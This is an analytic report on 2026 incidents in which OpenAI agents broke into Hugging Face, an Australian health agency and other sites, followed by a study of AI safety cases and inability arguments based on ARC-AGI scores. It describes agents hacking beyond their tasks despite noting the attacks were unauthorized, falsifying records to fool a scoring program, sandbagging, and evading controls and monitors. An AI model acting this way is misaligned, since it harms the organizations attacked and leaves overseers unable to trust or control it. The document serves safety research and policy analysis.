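The Hugging Face and Claude incidents both began with hacking exercises, but agents have reportedly also hacked while doing other tasks. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes cases found by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight. In these cases, OpenAI agents attacked an Australian health agency, a university library and a public data service while looking for ordinary information. They turned to hacking when they couldn't find it on the sites' public pages.

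On the day Transluce published its findings, the Australian government said OpenAI's agents had broken into another agency, which held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agents had seen non-public information and gained write access to file servers. The break-in happened in June, but the government said OpenAI did not tell it until September 10.

It is less clear how long these attacks went on or whether anyone has fully stopped them. Transluce found strong evidence of activity as early as March and signs that it continued until at least September 16, although OpenAI had announced stricter controls on August 18. In the most recent cases, the agents seem to have tried and failed to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade on it. If Transluce's dates are right, the agents were harder to stop, even for the company that ran them, than the end of the Hugging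 Face attack suggests.

By October 1, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That total may include minor cases, so it is not a count of successful break-ins. Still, these episodes matter more than the Hugging Face attack for judging everyday risk, because customers often give agents tasks like looking up statistics.

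### How reliable are the accounts?

Much of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. These companies have the best records, but they also have an interest in how people see the incidents. OpenAI's early account was incomplete. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the scoring program had been the more important motive. The difference may simply reflect how little anyone understood at first.

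The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI defined its scope, which left out the agents' earlier behavior in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had six days on site and around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

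The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ChatGPT harness and instructions. But customers run far more agents than a company does in one test, so even this lower rate could still produce incidents. Transluce also found that agents resorted to hacking in tasks that did not involve it.

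### Negligence or a warning?

The best-known skeptics blamed people for the incidents. LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that he had "zero concerns" about them.

LeCun has a strong case on prevention. OpenAI itself concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had it been running at the time. An OpenAI safety researcher has also criticized the industry's handling of security, saying that cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers are badly divided and need to work together (Forlini, 2026, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*).

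His claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is less convincing. People had told them to use a specific flaw in a specific program. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, then did it anyway. One agent hesitated because its users had not asked it to harm a real company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents that sacrificed their own exercises for the group strayed even further from what people had asked. Others read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to join, so agents with the same instructions behaved differently.

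Michael I. Jordan was harsher about OpenAI, telling Cerf that it had been running "rather stupid experiments" by letting agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging them. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. OpenAI did find that its training had rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment, which may have made the attack more likely. But it had also tried to isolate the agents, so Jordan exaggerated when he said it let them do whatever they wanted.

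Jordan's comparison is a good argument for better engineering, but it does not support the idea that unintelligent systems are safe. Chemical engineers work hard to prevent explosions, which are dangerous despite having no intelligence. LeCun's explanation likewise implies that a lack of fluid intelligence did not protect anyone.

Jerry Kaplan objected mainly to the public reaction. In October he told Lehmann that the debate about AI had become "a real clown show" and that people should focus on "near term, obvious" risks. The summer's break-ins fit that description. Someone can agree with Kaplan that the agents had no wish to wipe out humanity and still consider their behavior an urgent problem.

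Many safety researchers accept that the companies were careless but expect worse from more capable agents. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". In *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that escapes might be "the new normal". He worried most about the agents' ability to set up their own communication channels, which groups of agents might use to develop goals that no person had given them.

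The skeptics could reply that nothing like this has yet produced a lasting escape, and that companies are fixing the weaknesses the agents used. OpenAI now isolates its sandboxes more strictly and monitors the reasoning of its more capable models during tests. If these measures work, the incidents may come to look like early accidents that the industry learned from. But the agents had already got around one set of fixes in July, and some attacks may have continued after OpenAI tightened its controls in August.

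Much depends on how quickly people notice rogue agents. OpenAI ended the Hugging Face episode soon after it understood what was happening, but by then agents had been using the new message board for 11 days. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but they worked hard to deceive the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained records that agents had falsified, so that a command appeared to do one thing while the agent did another. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. But human investigators rely on the same records, so agents that tried as hard to deceive people as to deceive the scoring program could have stayed unnoticed for longer.

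## Can a developer rely on missing adaptability as a safety argument?

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed a requirement for companies that train leading models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Before continuing such training, they would have to explain in a structured document why it is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal document as a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use.

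*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four types, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if a credible head of security vouches for its safety (deference). The skeptics' claim about fluid intelligence is an inability argument, which means that the system is supposed to be safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. Such an argument has to hold even if someone puts the system on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

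### What an inability argument has to show

The developer first asks a red team, a group of experts who think like attackers, to list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. Testing these plans directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out the plans could also do. In one plan, an agent supports itself on the internet until it has accumulated a lot of money. As a proxy task, Clymer and colleagues suggest having the agent open an account without help on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs.

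The developer then has to show that:

- a system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the plans
- the system fails them even after extra training on those tasks, for example on recordings of people doing them
- this training brings out whatever ability the system has
- the system will keep failing for as long as the safety case applies, even if it learns or people modify it
- the red team has not missed a plan that a user or the system itself might find

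The extra training is there because it is much easier to prove that a system can do something than that it can't. One successful break-in proves that an agent can break in, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions. A more advanced system might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even extra training can miss an ability if the system would succeed by a method that isn't in the recordings.

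Since no red team thinks of everything, Clymer and colleagues also want a margin of safety, where the developer shows that the system fails even easier versions of each task. They rate this evidence as potentially strong, but only for weak systems. A system that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the red team's list.

### The skeptics' claim as a safety case

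Clymer and colleagues include Chollet's 2019 work in their list of existing tests for dangerous capabilities, so using it this way is not far-fetched. A developer who wanted to rely on missing adaptability would have to defend four claims:

1. Every plan that could lead to a loss of control includes a step that requires a certain amount of fluid intelligence.
2. Any system with that much fluid intelligence would score above a certain mark on a test of unfamiliar puzzles or games.
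3. This system would score below the mark even with the best harness and training that anyone could give it.
4. It will stay below the mark until the developer tests it again.

The conclusion depends on all four claims being true. If the developer is 90 percent sure of each and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If any claim is false, the developer has not shown that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, although a catastrophe would not necessarily follow. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. For the chance of at least one false claim to be that low, the developer would have to be about 99.975 percent sure of each.

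### Puzzles and harmful plans

An open takeover plausibly requires fluid intelligence, but it is doubtful that a plan carried out by a trusted insider or a worm-like agent on neglected machines does. A developer could limit the safety case to takeover, but would then need another argument for other kinds of loss of control.

A low puzzle score is also weak evidence that an agent can't carry out a harmful plan. Puzzles and harmful plans may draw on some of the same abilities, but someone who is bad at tennis may still be able to swim the English Channel, even though both require fitness. Failing at a step the plan requires is stronger evidence. An agent that can't open an account can't earn its living online, for example, whereas no harmful plan requires it to move a block around a colored maze.

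ARC Prize's July 9, 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Between July 10 and July 13, agents running on Sol and another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Sol was not the main model in the attack, but if a developer had concluded from its score that it could not take part in a serious break-in, that safety case would have been wrong within days.

The scoring formula makes low scores look more reassuring than they are. Because it squares the ratio of human actions to the system's, a system that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline would score 1/3.6², or about 8 percent. That system can still solve the levels, and an intruder can often succeed even when working slowly. A safety case would therefore have to include how many levels the system finished as well as its score.

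The red team can also miss a plan, as OpenAI did when it overlooked the way out through its software store. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the developer's safety case. They took the term from an inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. The inquiry proposed risk cases to make reviewers look for ways a system could fail.

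### Fair tests and safety tests

Chollet's rule against harnesses built for his test is sensible for comparing intelligence, but applying it in a safety case would be a mistake. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model, or an agent trying to improve itself, could build whatever harness worked best.

Training a system on the test's games makes them familiar, so the score then measures skill rather than adaptability. But without that training, the test may fail to bring out some of the system's abilities. A reasonable compromise is to train the system on many other games, give it the best available harness, and test it on hidden games. Entrants in ARC Prize's contests already do something similar. The result is still only a lower bound on what the system can do, since a better harness may appear later.

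This uncertainty can be large. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol's score ranged from 13.3 to 95.35 percent depending on the harness. For models that might be sandbagging, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) recommends either testing in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. The same caution makes sense when a harness hides a model's ability. For Sol, the upper limit would have been close to a perfect score, so its developer could not have argued that it was safe because it lacked adaptability.

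### How long a low score stays valid

A safety argument that relied on Sol's 7.8 percent score would have been weakened before the end of July, when OpenAI's researchers showed how much a better harness raised that score. The developer would have needed a new argument for its next model by September 2, 55 days after Sol's result, when GPT-6 Astra scored far higher even with the standard harness.

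Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers watch for better harnesses and withdraw a model if it becomes dangerous. This works only while the developer controls the weights. A developer that has published them can't withdraw the model, so its safety argument has to cover every harness anyone will ever build for it.

A margin of safety buys time, and a simple formula gives the amount. If an ability doubles every *T* months and a system is a factor of *M* short of the dangerous level, the margin lasts

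*T* × log₂(*M*) months

In November 2026, the time horizons METR measures were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a model had a tenth of the dangerous horizon, a successor would reach it in about a year. At the seven-month doubling time METR had found in early 2025, this would have taken almost two years. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose too abruptly to show a steady trend, so the same calculation can't be done for them.

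An inability claim has already lapsed this way in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated Sol and earlier models below Critical, its highest level of hacking ability. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it.

### What the companies measure

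Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework that sets out which abilities would require stronger precautions. These are the thresholds most relevant to loss of control in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, and in OpenAI's framework of April 2025:

| Company | Risk | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sabotage by a misaligned system | Wide access to sensitive systems and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive, so that irreversible sabotage is plausible |
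| Anthropic | Automated research | AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that probably helps to double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| OpenAI | Cyberattack (Critical) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a goal alone |

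Both companies base their thresholds on what a system can do in a particular kind of work or on the effect it has, and neither mentions ARC-AGI or any other test of fluid intelligence. When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025, it similarly based levels on how well a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight.

Definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic associate novelty with some of the worst outcomes. OpenAI considers new methods of attack the most serious because they are rare and hard to predict, and Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel biological weapons. But a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks without inventing a strategy, and *Path to Astra* attributes Astra's rating to its ability to find and exploit flaws.

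OpenAI's framework treats long-range autonomy and autonomous replication less strictly, though these abilities are closer to a lasting escape. It lists them only as "research categories", for which the company was still working out threat models and tests. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

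OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated their models' limitations as a reason to consider them safe. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had made it confident that they were safe to deploy, and warned that this would soon change. Anthropic's policy allows a safety case against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, while the risk is only plausible. Developers would have to show specifically that a model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices.

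*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and would have to move on as systems improved. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described combining alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. These measures support control and trustworthiness arguments, which cost more to make than inability arguments. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. Companies therefore have a financial reason to keep relying on inability arguments for too long.

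Outside testing would help counter this. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that several outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies, not companies, should decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold statement

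Anthropic relied partly on what it expected from future models when it said in its securities filing of November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its policy allows this because the threshold requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, which together count as a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

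The day before the filing, Anthropic published a safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold or was close to replacing its researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the safety document and the filing can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

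Anthropic had good reason not to wait for clear measurements. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. The company admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. The measurements can also be hard to interpret. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated from the unpublished version of the report that the factor was 1.97. Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

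Outsiders may also be unable to check a developer's forecasts. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it did not allow METR to publish. The filing does not specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

The statement concerns the speed of research, so it does not mean that Anthropic's models can escape human control. But it undermines any safety case based on missing adaptability, because the developer must also predict that its systems will stay below the threshold. A company that expects AI to progress twice as fast as before can make that prediction only for a short time.

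Meeting the threshold also has milder consequences than it once would have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy instead lists the company's plans, such as keeping complete records of its AI development and having AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

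### What novelty tests are good for

Tests of fluid intelligence can still tell a developer something about the more demanding scenarios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being able to do AI research entirely on its own, and the same chance of being able to carry out lasting sabotage as an insider. Among models that can do the research, 95 percent would get a high score on a novelty test. Among those that can carry out the sabotage, only 60 percent would, because familiar skills are often enough. In both cases, 40 percent of the models that lack the ability would score high anyway. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

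| Ability | Before the test | After a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research | 10% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Lasting sabotage by an insider | 10% | 6.9% | 14% |

A low score makes autonomous research look much less likely but hardly changes the estimate for sabotage. The result for research is reassuring only if the test brings out the model's full ability. If a poor harness made half of the capable models score low, the chance of autonomous research after a low score would be 8.5 percent, almost the same as before the test.

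A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, but it gives the developer a reason to run slower and more expensive tests of the model's ability to do research, strategize and evade human opponents. ARC Prize's tests suit this purpose because an outside organization runs them on hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-4 may be even more informative because it will test for the kind of invention that fully automated research seems to need. Developers could decide before its release which score would lead them to tighten their precautions, so that their own model's result doesn't influence the choice.
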